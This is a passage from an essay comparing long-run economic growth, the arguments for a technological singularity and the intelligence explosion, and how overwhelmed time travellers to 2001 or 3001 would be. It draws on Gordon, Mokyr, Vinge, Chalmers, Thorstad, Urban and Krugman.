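Education and additional capital contributed about the same amount to growth in each period, so Gordon credits the faster growth of 1920–1970 to innovation. Total factor productivity rose almost three times as fast in those years as before or afterwards. Nordhaus checked this with other data in a review of Gordon's book for The New York Review of Books, and found that total factor productivity grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1890 to 1970 and by 1.0 per cent from 1970 to 2014. The slowdown therefore also appears in his data, but not the burst of growth that Gordon found during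 the Depression and the Second World War.

Output per hour did not slow down by the difference measure, because it gained more each year after 1970 than it had before. Gordon's case for a special century therefore depends on percentages, or on benefits that the statistics don't include. He thinks these benefits were larger before 1970, and cites running water, indoor bathrooms and the fall in infant mortality from 22 per cent in 1890 to less than 1 per cent in modern times.

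Nordhaus agrees that official figures miss a lot, and uses lighting to show how. Lighting a space for 50,000 hours costs about $350 with ordinary bulbs and about $35 with an LED bulb, including electricity. A dollar now buys ten times as much light, but statisticians link the new bulb into their price index as though a dollar still bought the same amount, so measured output leaves out the gain. The same thing happened when kerosene replaced oil lamps and when electric bulbs replaced kerosene.

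### Invention, use and the delay between them

Gordon (2015), in *The Future of Economic Growth*, notes that inventors achieved breakthroughs in electric light, the internal combustion engine and wireless transmission within a few weeks in 1879. In *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005), the energy historian Vaclav Smil puts the peak of invention slightly later, in the 1880s, the decade of the first central power stations, practical transformers, the steam turbine and Karl Benz's motor car. By this account, the twentieth century mostly improved and spread what the 1880s had invented.

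In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), David Edgerton argues that historians should judge an era by which technologies people used, how widely they used them, and how much better those technologies were than the alternatives, rather than by its inventions. Horses, for instance, were essential to the German army in the Second World War, long after the invention of the lorry. Much of Gordon's evidence supports this approach. James Watt had a workable steam engine by 1781, but the United States built 85 per cent of its railway mileage between 1860 and 1910.

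The technology in use is also what matters to a time traveller, because he sees what is in the streets and houses around him. A visitor to 2001 would have seen aircraft and mobile phones, but also bicycles and corrugated iron, and the mix would have differed greatly between Chicago and a village in Niger.

Mokyr accepts that many of the inventions Gordon describes could happen only once, but doubts that the supply of important ones is running out. He argues that economists designed measures such as gross domestic product (GDP) for an economy of "wheat and steel", and that these measures miss more as services and new products take up a larger share of spending. American supermarkets stocked about 9,000 products on average in 1975 and almost 47,000 in 2008. The measures also overstate past growth because they don't subtract the damage from coal smoke, leaded petrol or overfishing. If a wind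 farm replaces a coal plant and its electricity costs 15.5 cents instead of 15, measured productivity falls by about 3 per cent even though the air is cleaner.

His main reason for optimism is that science and technology improve each other. Better instruments, from the telescope to X-ray crystallography, led to discoveries that made further inventions possible. This feedback also makes progress harder to reverse than the earlier growth based on trade. The wars and political disasters after 1914 did terrible harm, but they did not set back the world's long-run growth the way earlier wars had often set back prosperous regions.

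The measurement argument is less convincing than the one about science. Statistics have always missed much of the benefit of new goods, so Mokyr's argument works only if the errors have grown. He thinks they have, and says nobody has convincingly shown otherwise, but he offers no estimate of the change. Nordhaus's lighting example also applies to the special century at least as strongly as to recent decades. But neither Gordon's forecast nor Mokyr's reaches far into the next millennium. Gordon predicts slow growth only to 2040, and even his rate of 1.2 per cent a year would multiply output per hour 150,000-fold if it lasted until 3001.

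### Kurzweil's ranking of the centuries

Kurzweil claimed in 2001 that the nineteenth century brought more technological change than the nine centuries before it, and that the first 20 years of the twentieth brought more than all of the nineteenth. The first claim fits Maddison's figures fairly well. World output per person rose by $231 between 1000 and 1820 and by $858 between 1820 and 1913. The percentage increase was also larger in the later period, despite its being much shorter.

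The second part, that the years from 1900 to 1920 brought more change than the entire nineteenth century, fits the evidence badly, whether one counts inventions, their use, or income. American output per person rose by about $2,800 between 1820 and 1900, and by $1,210 in the next 13 years. Twenty years at that later pace would have brought only about two-thirds of the nineteenth-century gain. The same calculation for Britain gives only about a quarter. Most of the inventions that Gordon and Smil emphasise came before 1900, and their largest effects on productivity came after 1920.

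### Population and the curve that reached infinity

Over longer periods, the acceleration is easier to see in total population and output than in income per person. Roots of Progress estimates annual economic growth at less than a hundredth of a per cent in the Stone Age, a fraction of a per cent in the agricultural age and several per cent in the industrial age. Some researchers have concluded that this whole history of growth follows one super-exponential curve.

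The best-known attempt is a 1960 article in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They fitted world population, *N*, with a formula that is almost exactly hyperbolic:

*N* = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the calendar year. Population becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The formula matches Maddison's estimates reasonably well for many centuries:

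| Year | Formula | Maddison's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1000 | 187 million | 268 million |
| 1500 | 362 million | 438 million |
| 1820 | 913 million | 1.04 billion |
| 1950 | 2.4 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 2001 | 7.1 billion | 6.1 billion |

It fails after 2001. For the start of 2025, it gives about 96 billion people, but the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the long acceleration in 1993. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so a population twice as large produces ideas twice as fast. If *A* is the level of technology and *c* a constant, technology grows at the rate

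(1/*A*) · d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *N*

Land is limited, so output per person falls as population rises and equals *A*/*N*^*a*, where *a* measures how quickly crowding reduces it. Kremer then followed Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued in 1798 that population grows until incomes return to subsistence. If output per person stays at a fixed level, *N*^*a* must rise in proportion to *A*, and population grows at the rate

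(1/*N*) · d*N*/d*t* = (*c*/*a*) · *N*

The growth rate is proportional to population itself, and this produces a hyperbola. More people have more ideas, which feed more people.

Kremer also had evidence that did not require a fitted curve. Rising seas at the end of the last Ice Age cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World. When Europeans arrived thousands of years later, the regions with more land and people generally had more advanced technology. But with so few regions, other differences between them could explain the pattern.

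His mechanism requires people to have more children as their incomes rise, and eventually they stopped doing so. As countries grew richer, death rates fell first and population surged, then birth rates fell too. Demographers call this the demographic transition. World population grew by 1.93 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973 but by only 1.62 per cent between 1973 and 2001, although there were far more people to have ideas. If growth had stayed hyperbolic, the rate would have kept rising. Mokyr notes that population growth is now slowing everywhere except Africa.

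### Whether output follows such a curve

Output could keep accelerating even after population departed from its earlier curve, because a richer society can spend more on research and machines even if it has fewer children. In 2020 David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The model's median path reached infinity around 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the forces behind past growth are unstable, not as a forecast of infinite output.

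The economist Robin Hanson had described much the same history differently in 2000, as a few exponential phases, which he called growth modes, separated by fairly rapid transitions. Output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and every 15 years or less in the industrial era. In this model growth can be steady for a long time and then jump to a faster mode, so there is no critical date.

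Maddison's estimates fit neither Hanson's model nor a simple hyperbola well. World output doubled about every 460 years between 1000 and 1500 and every 215 years between 1500 and 1820. These doubling times are much shorter than Hanson's farming-era figure, and suggest that growth was already speeding up before industrialisation. But growth later slowed, from a doubling every 15 years between 1950 and 1973 to one every 23 years between 1973 and 2001. Hyperbolic growth allows for random setbacks, but a slowdown lasting decades close to the critical date is strong evidence against a simple hyperbola.

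Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed the evidence in 2020, doubted that it could support a hyperbola. Most of the apparent acceleration before 1500 comes from the kind of population estimates that Guinnane calls guesses. McEvedy and Jones sometimes inferred populations from their view of a country's economy, so using their figures to test a theory of economic growth is partly circular. Without the early data, the main evidence left is the rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution, which one large transition explains as well as continuous acceleration does.

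A law of acceleration that had held for 10,000 years would be a reason to expect even faster growth by 3001, but a single transition, however large, is much weaker evidence about whether another will follow.

### How long growth can continue

In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that even steady growth at the rate people now think of as normal can't last for many more millennia, and that the present is therefore an unusual time. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy.

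Mokyr, by contrast, calls it "palpable nonsense" that income per person must stop growing because the planet is finite. He argues that growth can save resources as well as consume them, as when an LED bulb produces more light from less electricity. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because saving resources can sustain growth for centuries, but it is hard to see how people could keep doubling the value they get from the same atoms every 35 years for 8,000 years.

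At 2 per cent annual growth, the economy would be about 400 million times larger by 3001, but still far from exhausting Karnofsky's atoms. Energy could become a problem much earlier. People used about 13 trillion watts in 2001. If their use grew by only 1 per cent a year, then before 3001 it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. To sustain 2 per cent economic growth until 3001, people would have to get vastly more value from each unit of energy or move much of the economy into space.

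## The singularity argument

According to the singularity argument, technology will eventually produce minds more intelligent than any human, and those minds will take over the work of invention. The growth of the last thousand years came from people whose tools improved each century but whose brains stayed much the same. Rising incomes and cheaper computing don't imply that more intelligent minds will appear, so neither a century in which these trends flatten nor two more centuries of Moore's law would settle whether the argument is right.

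### Three arguments with one name

Writers use the word "singularity" for at least three different arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky separated them in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies advanced AI, and gave each school of thought a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim. The last column of the table adds what each school implies for a visitor from 2001.

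| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Why 3001 would overwhelm the visitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology speeds its own progress, so the past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Ten centuries of ever larger gains have piled up |
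| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict anything about it | He cannot follow the thinking of whoever runs the world |
| Intelligence explosion (I. J. Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can design still smarter minds | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, until physical limits intervene | Technology has gone far beyond anything human inventors could have managed |

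Of the three singularity arguments, only accelerating change depends on smooth exponential progress. The event horizon argument requires superhuman minds to appear before 3001, by any route and despite any delays. The intelligence explosion argument requires a feedback loop, which may start late and need not follow a regular curve.

Yudkowsky thought that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099 contradicts the event horizon claim, under which that period is unpredictable. They also assume that superhuman designers would improve chips no faster than human ones do. Yak Wax's post has the same problem, because it appeals to the singularity but its figure of several billion makes sense only if progress stays on a known curve for a thousand years.

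An old Extropian FAQ instead defined the singularity as the time when technological development is fastest, just before it begins to slow. Yudkowsky objected that this definition comes with no argument. It also describes the midpoint of a logistic curve, so it implies that progress will slow, which is the opposite of what most people mean by a singularity.

### Vinge's horizon

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four possible routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, so he based the dates partly on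 Moore's law, but he relied on an analogy to describe what would happen afterwards.

Vinge argued that animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that could run such trials much faster than humans would create a gap as large as the one between humans and other animals. Developments that people had expected to take a million years, if they happened at all, would probably arrive in the next century. Vinge called this "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

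Vinge did not count rapid progress by itself as a singularity. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of accelerating technology that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge expected progress without superhuman minds to produce only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". By this standard, a visitor to 3001 could find a billion times as many inventions even if no singularity had occurred.

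Vinge also did not think that faster thinking was enough. He called a human-like mind running at high speed "weakly superhuman", and guessed that a dog's mind, run very fast, would not gain any human insight from "a thousand years of doggy living". This matters for arguments based on computing speed, because faster chips by themselves give only weak superhumanity.

Vinge also wrote that if he was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. People would have very powerful machines and perhaps a golden age, but progress would end there. Progress in ordinary processors did slow at about that time. But the slowdown is weak evidence against him, because it was mainly caused by heat, and AI developers moved to other chips and kept improving their systems.

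Vinge's dates matter much less for comparing the two travellers. He wrote that he would sometimes feel more comfortable looking at these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty. If superhuman minds arrived in 2600, his forecast would be wrong by centuries, but a visitor to 3001 would still find them in charge.

### Whether prediction fails at one particular date

In July 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked Eugene Leitl, another list member, whether the event horizon meant that Hanson's own forecast of 2098 would be no more accurate, on average, than one his ancestor could have made in 1898. Leitl answered "Essentially, yes", provided that a singularity came before 2098. In that case, he said, only the laws of physics would rule out any outcome, and they rule out few.

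Hanson proposed six quantities as a test, including the number of human descendants his ancestor would have in 2098, their typical mass, how long they would live and their most common religion. He argued that a rational forecaster who knows more will do better on average, even if the new knowledge makes him less certain. Suppose the forecaster of 1898 gives the true answer a probability of one in a million because he has never considered anything like it. The forecaster of 1998 has heard stranger ideas, so he spreads his probabilities more widely and gives it one in a thousand. His forecast is much better, even though he is still very unlikely to name the right answer.

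Leitl replied that the quantities might stop making sense. For example, it might be impossible to count individuals if identity lost its usual meaning, and "age" and "death" could lose theirs too. He conceded that Hanson's forecast would be more accurate than his ancestor's, but thought the improvement would have no practical use. He also admitted that he was exaggerating on purpose and preferred more conservative scenarios.

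Forecasting always becomes more difficult as the interval grows, whichever dates one picks. Hanson wrote that Leitl needed a stronger claim, that there is a special date *S* such that any forecast from before *S* to after it is harder than the length of the interval alone would make it. Leitl had said that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson pointed out that there is a vast region between a wind-up toy and an incomprehensible god. If such gods are incomprehensible by definition, someone still has to show that any will ever exist.

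The arrival of superhuman minds would be a special date, because different minds would then be making the decisions. But it would not make every question equally hard, as Finney's comparison with insects shows. Insects probably lack understanding, so Finney considered instead the simple model of the world that guides their behaviour. A butterfly's model leads it to avoid large animals, which works quite well against people trying to catch it. Lice and cockroaches thrive among humans without understanding anything about human society. A visitor to 3001 could likewise learn what to avoid and where to find food without understanding his hosts.

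When Vinge joined the discussion on the Extropians email list (1998) that September, he reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and it would make further progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This is much weaker than claiming that the future would be totally unpredictable. Hanson was disappointed, and said it seemed to mean little more than that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Vinge also ranked "no singularity" second among the possible outcomes. He thought people might never get beyond existing ways of writing software, and so fail to manage its complexity.

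Damien Sullivan argued that much of the singularity had already happened, because a company links many minds and can produce things that none of them could grasp alone. He had heard that no single person fully understood a Boeing 747. If he is right, the traveller from 1001 would meet superhuman powers in 2001 that the traveller from 2001 has relied on all his life. This gives the broadcaster some support, but companies still consist of people, whose motives a medieval visitor would mostly recognise. He might not recognise the motives of the minds Vinge imagined.

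### Good's feedback loop

Of the three arguments, only the intelligence explosion has a definite mechanism. The statistician I. J. Good proposed it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

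The passage leaves open how much better each machine would be and how long the next would take to build. A simple equation shows how much depends on this:

d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *I*^*p*

Here *I* is the ability of the best available designers, set at 1 at the start, *c* is the initial growth rate and *p* is the strength of the feedback. The percentage growth rate is *c* · *I*^(*p* − 1). If *p* is less than 1, this rate falls as *I* rises, so growth continues but fades in percentage terms. If *p* equals 1, the rate is constant and *I* = e^(*ct*). For any other value of *p* the solution is

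*I* = [1 + (1 − *p*)*ct*]^(1/(1 − *p*))

When *p* is greater than 1, the expression in square brackets shrinks to zero after 1/((*p* − 1)*c*) years, and *I* then becomes infinite. Every case in the following table starts in 2001 with growth of 2 per cent a year.

| Feedback strength *p* | Level after 50 years | Level after 1,000 years | Year when the formula reaches infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
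| 0 | 2.0 | 21 | never |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 121 | never |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 59,000 | never |
| 1 | 2.7 | 485 million | never |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | no value | 2501 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | no value | 2101 |
| 2 | infinite | no value | 2051 |

Feedback strengths of 0.9 and 1.1 produce almost the same level after 50 years, so we could not distinguish them using half a century of rough data on technological progress. By 3001, the level has risen 59,000-fold with a strength of 0.9, whereas with 1.1 it reached infinity five centuries earlier.

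The value of *p* depends on two opposing effects. Better designers get more research done, but each further improvement may require more research than the last. If the amount of research rises as *I*^*a* and the difficulty of each gain as *I*^*b*, then *p* = *a* − *b*. According to Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Bostrom makes a similar distinction in his later work on superintelligence. He divides "optimization power", the quality-weighted effort put into improving a system, by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of improvement.

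Increasing difficulty therefore does not rule out an explosion. The exponent *a* could be well above 1, because more capable machines may also run faster and exist in more copies. If *a* were 1.5, *p* would be 1.1 with *b* at 0.4, but 0.9 with *b* at 0.6. Nobody has measured either exponent well enough to tell which case is right.

Hanson raised the question of evidence in September 1998. He pointed out that economic growth had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years though human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the previous century without growth increasing much. Finney answered that computers were still too small a part of the world's total thinking power to make a difference, but would account for most of it within a few decades if Moore's law continued. Hanson replied that output might then double every two years, but he was not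 sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. That rate would be more than fast enough for Yak Wax's factor of several billion.

No real quantity becomes infinite. If we add the factor (1 − *I*/*K*) to the equation, where *K* is a ceiling set by physics, growth in each case with *p* above 1 is steep and then levels off. A visitor who skips a thousand years sees only where the process ended, so the height of the ceiling matters far more to him than the speed of growth. An explosion that takes a few months in 2051 and one that takes a century after 2400 could both have reached the same ceiling by the time he arrives.

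### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument so that opponents could say which step they reject. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, means a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

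1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument's timeline fits easily before 3001. Each premise is conditional on there being no defeater, meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

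Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to copy its workings in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Since unthinking evolution produced human intelligence, deliberate design should be able to do so too. For the second premise, he relied on methods that people can extend. Programmers can usually improve a program or a learning method, whereas a more accurate copy of a brain would not be cleverer.

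The third premise repeats Good's step. If each machine can build another that is 10 per cent more intelligent, intelligence multiplies more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. The crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He acknowledges that it might fail. If a 10 per cent gain led to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above the starting point, however many machines were built.

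Chalmers distinguished this process from a speed explosion, in which machines become faster without becoming cleverer. Suppose processor speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are programs running on those processors. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The laws of physics would stop this short of infinity, but he saw little reason to think human brains are near the limit of what physics allows.

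The argument also depends on how one measures intelligence, just as the comparison of the two millennia depends on whether one measures differences or ratios. Chalmers pointed out that if his argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on some other, such as a logarithmic one, so he restated it without a general measure of intelligence. The restated argument needs only some ability that improves itself, such as programming, and some link between that ability and the others people care about. He found such a link more plausible for science than for happiness. An explosion in programming ability would matter to a visitor only as far as it changed what he met in 3001.

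Chalmers thought that the most likely obstacles to a singularity were motivational. People might decide not to build such machines, or the machines might see no reason to build their successors. He doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. A fifty-year ban would be enough to make Vinge's forecast wrong, but it would have to last nearly a thousand years to protect the visitor to 3001.

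### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but disputes what is supposed to follow. He takes the singularity hypothesis to say that a long period of accelerating growth will leave machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for this. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Most defenders therefore assume hyperbolic growth. In Bostrom's model, intelligence first doubles after seven and a half months. It has risen a thousandfold just before the end of the eighteenth month, and the formula reaches infinity at 18 months.

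Thorstad calls this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he finds Chalmers's evidence thin. Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He said a relatively small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but could not have designed a computer. And it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, so the example does not show even one full cycle of the loop.

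These criticisms seem right. They leave the proportionality thesis without much support, although they don't show that it is false.

Thorstad's other objections concern what would slow the loop down. Good ideas become harder to find, as the falling productivity of chip research shows. In medicine, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that artificial researchers would not escape this, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them. Even a small decline in research productivity would grow very large over many cycles of improvement.

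Defenders can accept all of this and still expect an explosion. In some standard models of economic growth, output reaches infinity in finite time despite strong diminishing returns to research, if machines can do almost all useful work and the economy can spend its output on building more of them. The number of researchers then grows with the technology they create, as it did in Kremer's account of early population growth. In terms of the feedback equation, Thorstad shows that *b* is positive, but he needs to show that *a* is less than 1 + *b*. His compounding argument also applies if *p* is slightly above 1, because the small surplus builds up over many cycles.

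The objection that bottlenecks set the pace of the whole loop is harder to answer. Better hardware depends on mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight. But many of these delays last years or decades, so they are stronger objections to an explosion within months than to superhuman technology by 3001. Physical limits, another of Thorstad's objections, apply whatever the date.

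He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Transistor counts on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil.

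For chess, however, this result depends on the scale used to measure strength. The usual scale is Elo points, and every 400-point advantage multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. A linear rise in Elo points is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Thorstad invited defenders to produce a measure of ability that has grown exponentially. METR's task lengths are one candidate. They doubled about every seven months from 2019, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Over nearly the same period, the computing used to train leading language models grew fivefold a year, so each doubling of computing went with tasks about 1.7 times as long. This is much better than the linear improvement Thorstad describes, but task length grew less than proportionally to computing, and some of the growth came from better training methods.

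Researchers in the field were divided even before the recent advances. In a 2017 email survey, researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences rated how likely the intelligence explosion argument was to be broadly correct. Half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely, 29 per cent likely or quite likely, and the rest put the chance at about even.

### Evidence from AI that helps to build AI

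Good's loop is no longer purely hypothetical, because AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology, and chip production. AI will probably automate the software loop first, and this loop also has the shortest delays because it only requires training new models. Chip production will probably come last and has the longest delays, because companies have to build new factories.

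The strength of the bottleneck objection depends on which loops an explosion needs. If better software alone can keep progress accelerating, an explosion could begin without new factories. If it can't, software and chip technology might still do so together, since better chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. An explosion that needs all three loops could go no faster than people and machines can build factories.

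An explosion in technological progress could matter even if it never approached infinity. In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could produce a century of progress in a decade. If that tenfold pace somehow continued, the traveller to 3001 would arrive after the equivalent of nearly ten thousand years of progress at the old rate.

Some leaders of AI companies say that the singularity has already begun. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "we are now in the singularity", but he also described the transition as part of "one crazy exponential" with no single decisive tipping point. His description is of accelerating change rather than Vinge's horizon or Good's explosion, and a plain exponential has no special date. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun in 2026.

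Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research was still too weak to sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's terms, this would mean that each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, so progress still depends on human researchers and larger budgets. Anthropic, where AI systems now lead part of the research, found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research.

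Bottlenecks could explain why there has been no doubling. If AI takes over half of the research work and people get no faster at the rest, the pace can at most double. For the tenfold pace that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, AI would have to take over at least 90 per cent. The loop could therefore look weak for years and strengthen quickly once AI can do nearly all of the work. It could also stay weak if the last few per cent consist of experiments and construction that no amount of intelligence can speed up.

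## Whether a visitor from the past would be overwhelmed

The broadcaster's claim is about how a visitor would feel, which we can't determine from a growth rate. The word "overwhelmed" can mean at least three things. New sights may frighten or stun the visitor. He may not understand how the machines work or why people act as they do. Or he may be unable to feed himself, find his way or stay out of danger without help.

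Shock, confusion and difficulty coping can each occur without the others. Most people who use a mobile phone could not explain how it works, but they cope with it well enough. A nervous passenger may understand exactly why an aeroplane stays up and still be terrified. A doctor who emigrates may find nothing shocking or puzzling in her new country's hospitals, yet have no licence to work in them. So one time traveller might be more shocked than another but have less difficulty managing daily life.

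### Urban's Die Progress Unit

The best-known attempt to compare shocks across history is partly a joke. In *The AI Revolution*, an essay on his blog Wait But Why, Tim Urban (2015) imagined bringing a man from 1750 to 2015. Urban thought the shock of seeing cars, live sport from a thousand miles away and a map on a phone might kill the man. Urban defined a Die Progress Unit as the amount of progress a traveller must skip to die of shock on arrival.

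In the text that Gizmodo reprinted, Urban then repeated the thought experiment with earlier hosts. If the man from 1750 fetched someone from 1500, the visitor would marvel at the new physics and maps but would survive. For the shock to be fatal, the visitor would have to come from about 12,000 BC, before farming and cities. A host from 12,000 BC would have to go back more than 100,000 years, to someone who had never seen fire or heard language. Enough progress to kill a visitor with shock therefore took over 100,000 years the first time, about 12,000 the second and a couple of centuries the third. Urban suggested that the next such advance might take only a couple of decades.

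Urban imagined every reaction behind these intervals and observed none. He also placed the breaks near the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which most people already regard as turning points. The intervals give little guidance about how long the next one will last. By his dates, they shrank about sevenfold and then about 52-fold. The next interval would last about 36 years if it shrank sevenfold and about five years if it shrank 52-fold.

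Urban repeated the story in a talk, with George Washington as the man from 1750 and Leonardo da Vinci as the guest from 1500. Knowledge at Wharton, writing about the talk, described the unit as tongue-in-cheek "but not entirely". Urban was serious about the acceleration. He argued, for example, that a teenager of 2015 would feel more out of place in 1985 than the hero of the film *Back to the Future* (1985) feels in 1955, because more changed between 1985 and 2015 than between 1955 and 1985.

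In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, written while he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Muehlhauser (2015) called this claim "heavily debated". He thought it might be true of information technology but false of most other fields, such as energy and transport. He named Gordon and Cowen among those who think innovation has slowed, and also pointed to their critics. Muehlhauser did not discuss the Die Progress Unit itself, and he thought most of Urban's essay did not depend on the claim. Urban repeats Kurzweil's estimate that the years 2000 to 2014 brought as much progress as the whole twentieth century, but he also calls 2008 to 2015 "less groundbreaking", which is some evidence against the claim.

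Even with accurate intervals, the unit could not show which of the two travellers in Clarke's novel had skipped more progress. The one from 1001 would die of shock in 2001, since a man from 1750 would. If the next unit really takes a few decades, the one from 2001 would die in 3001 as well. Each death would show only that the traveller had skipped at least one unit.

### Kitchens and homes

Comparisons of ordinary homes have better evidence. *The Kitchen Test*, a Marginal Revolution post by the economist Tyler Cowen, quotes a mid-1990s essay in which the economist Paul Krugman compared American life in 1918, in 1957 and in his own day. Krugman judged the change in the first interval "immensely greater", though the two intervals are about equally long. Cowen wrote that he had cooked happily in a 1950s kitchen. He also cited Alexander Field, who could find only three revolutionary kitchen appliances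 in eight decades: the dishwasher, the garbage disposer and the microwave oven.

Krugman updated the kitchen test in August 2009, in a public conversation with the science-fiction writer Charles Stross, quoted in Boing Boing's *Charlie Stross and Paul Krugman talk science fiction and economics* (2009). Krugman later extended the test to whole homes in a review of Gordon's history of American living standards (Krugman (2016), *Paul Krugman Reviews ‘The Rise and Fall of American Growth’*).

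| Visitor from | Enters | Krugman's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | a kitchen of the 1950s | a little cramped, but easy to use |
| the 1950s | a kitchen of 1909 | unhappy, but might just manage |
| 1909 | a kitchen of 1859 | hopeless |
| 2016 | a city apartment of the 1940s | basically functional, though without television or internet |
| 1940 | lodgings like those of 1870 | horrified and disgusted |

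Only the last row involves real visitors, since city people of 1940 could still find lodgings like those of 1870 in the rural South. Gordon's account of the two dates explains their disgust. First Things quotes him describing the house of 1870 as isolated and most houses in 1940 as "networked" by electricity, gas, telephone, water and sewer connections. In 1870, people carried their own water and burned candles or kerosene for light. Knowledge at Wharton notes that lamp accidents killed thousands every year.

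However, all the visitors in the table travel backwards, while the traveller to 3001 goes forwards. Someone going back mostly loses comforts and lacks old skills, such as keeping a coal stove alight, whereas someone going forwards meets new things that may be easier to use than the old ones. American Heritage describes how, between 1920 and 1960, the tap replaced the pump and bucket, and the electric washing machine replaced the washboard. A cook from 1859 might well be astonished by a 1957 kitchen, but she could learn to use a tap in seconds, while a cook from 1957 would need weeks to learn her job in 1859. Krugman's comparisons are therefore good evidence that home life changed most before about 1940, but weaker evidence about how well someone from an earlier period would have coped with the change.

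The blog post *Kitchen of the Future; Long Pork and Logistics* (2010) reaches a different result by imagining the writer's grandmother brought forward from her 1950s kitchen to his sister's. She would recognise the sink, and nearly all her surprises would come from food and family life rather than appliances. The hummus, dried seaweed and ostrich meat in the cupboards and refrigerator would baffle her, as would a kitchen that opened onto the rest of the house and served as the centre of family life. She would find it extraordinary that her granddaughter's husband cooked and cleaned.

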